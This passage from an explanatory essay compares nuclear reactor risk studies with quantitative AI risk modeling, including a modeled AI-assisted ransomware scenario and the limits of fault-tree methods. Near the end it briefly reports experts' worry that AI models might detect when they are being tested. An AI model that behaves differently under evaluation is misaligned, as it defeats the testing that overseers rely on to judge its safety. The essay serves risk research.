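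The aviation limit of one catastrophe per billion hours is set per hour of use, so the number of catastrophes it allows grows with use. If a billion people each used an AI system for an hour a week, they would accumulate 52 billion hours a year, and the limit would allow 52 catastrophes a year. An airliner catastrophe nearly always kills a few hundred people at most, but a catastrophe caused by an AI system used by a billion people has no similar upper bound on deaths.

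Checking compliance is also difficult. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which cites the nuclear goals, recommends that companies decide how much risk is too much and set limits on their models' capabilities accordingly. It recommends the capability limits as the better basis for decisions because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the political objection that society has never agreed on a tolerable level of risk from AI, and that promoters of the technology have offered talk of an arms race instead. It cites Chauncey Starr, whose call to compare technologies inspired the nuclear charts, to argue that acceptance of a risk can't be separated from how people perceive it. If a number from reactor regulation were applied to AI, the public consent behind it would therefore not carry over. *From nuclear safety to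 LLM security* (2025) borrows engineering strategies that don't require probabilities, such as dividing a system into compartments and designing it to fail safely.

### A modeled ransomware attack

A few researchers have begun to calculate AI risks step by step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium businesses, steal and encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The estimate without AI multiplies four numbers:

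10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The 0.064 is the chance that an attack succeeds. It is calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each step, from entering the network to encrypting the files, given that the previous step worked. The inputs come from security firms' surveys, past cases and expert review. As a check, the researchers calculated that these groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransom, which seemed plausible compared with the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024.

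The researchers then asked how each number would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular hacking tasks. Nine security experts gave estimates for the ransomware scenario, and a language model playing five imaginary experts gave estimates for all nine scenarios. The model's estimates for the ransomware scenario gave these yearly losses.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
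|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Models that solve the hardest tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the range in the first row is about 200 times the bottom, which is an error factor of 14 in each direction. The Reactor Safety Study claimed an error factor of 5. The input with the widest range is the chance of success, which runs from 0.4 to 15 percent. Attackers can now use better models than those of October 2025, so the second row may be closer to present conditions.

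The most likely loss in the first row is almost the same as the $102 million estimated without AI, but the long upper tail raises the average. Depending on which figure they used, someone could conclude from the same model that AI had made no difference or had made things worse. The two estimates of the most likely loss aren't strictly comparable, because the one without AI is a simple product and the other comes from a simulation.

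Narrower bounds can even make AI look helpful to defenders. In two of the nine scenarios, one of them ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated loss fell when attackers had AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrower bounds those experts gave. As with the core-melt estimates, narrower bounds lower the average even if the median stays the same.

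Even the wide range in the table is probably too narrow. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The calculation leaves out new defenses, new kinds of attack and the safeguards on AI models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the intervals express the experts' uncertainty only within the model. The Lewis group had found the reactor bounds too narrow for similar reasons. But Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, a warning missing from Rasmussen's summary.

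Links between the steps are another old problem. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be linked. Suppose an attack has three steps, and AI is equally likely to raise every step's success rate from 10 to 40 percent or to leave them all at 10 percent. Each step's average success rate is 25 percent, and multiplying the three averages gives 1.6 percent. The attack's correct chance of success is the average of 6.4 percent (if AI helps) and 0.1 percent (if it doesn't), which is 3.25 percent, about twice as high. Murray and colleagues reduce this error by making each step depend on the one before and on the AI's ability.

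The result is an average yearly loss, so it can't go directly onto a chart like those of 1975. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that officials may prefer to know the chance of losses above a given amount, which a frequency-consequence curve shows. An average still allows a rough comparison with other averages. A familiar hazard that costs $500 million a year would fall well inside the range in the first row, so the model can't show which is worse.

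### Calculating with weak data

Like Stephen Hanauer in 1972, some AI researchers think rough probabilities are better than none. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers mostly measure what a model can do, which is a source of risk rather than the risk itself. A test score can't show whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Murray and colleagues add that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree.

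The outbreak forecasts give some support to this argument. After forecasters saw the trial results and one another's estimates, their answers covered a much narrower range. The narrower range is useful if the new evidence was good, though people can also converge on a wrong answer.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, name the Reactor Safety Study as a particular inspiration because it showed that analysts could break a catastrophe into smaller events and combine their probabilities. They hope such models will also let people compare AI threats with established risks in other fields. They do not cite the study for its error factors or its disputed charts, but the parallels with both are relevant because they hope to make similar comparisons possible.

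The comparison with reactors has limits, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge some of them. Fault trees work best when analysts can list the ways a system might fail, and no such list exists for general-purpose AI. Rasmussen's team had fixed designs to study, failure records for pumps and valves, and a physical reason to think that only melting fuel could release much radioactivity. AI developers, as Touzet and colleagues explain, train a model on data instead of assembling it from parts they understand, so they have no complete blueprint of how it works.

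Hackers, unlike valves, also adapt to new defenses, and companies replace AI models within months, so a failure record can be out of date before it is long enough to use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that accidents in which people lose control of an AI system have no non-AI baseline to start from.

AI is easier to study than nuclear reactors in one respect, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times or give it to volunteers in a controlled trial. They could not deliberately melt down a hundred reactors to study the results. Tests of AI are informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that models might detect when they are being tested.

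Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarine industries combine probability estimates with firm requirements for the worst failures. So the nuclear industry could point to such requirements when the Lewis review questioned Rasmussen's numbers. AI developers have safeguards too, but they can't yet give comparable guarantees about how a model will behave.
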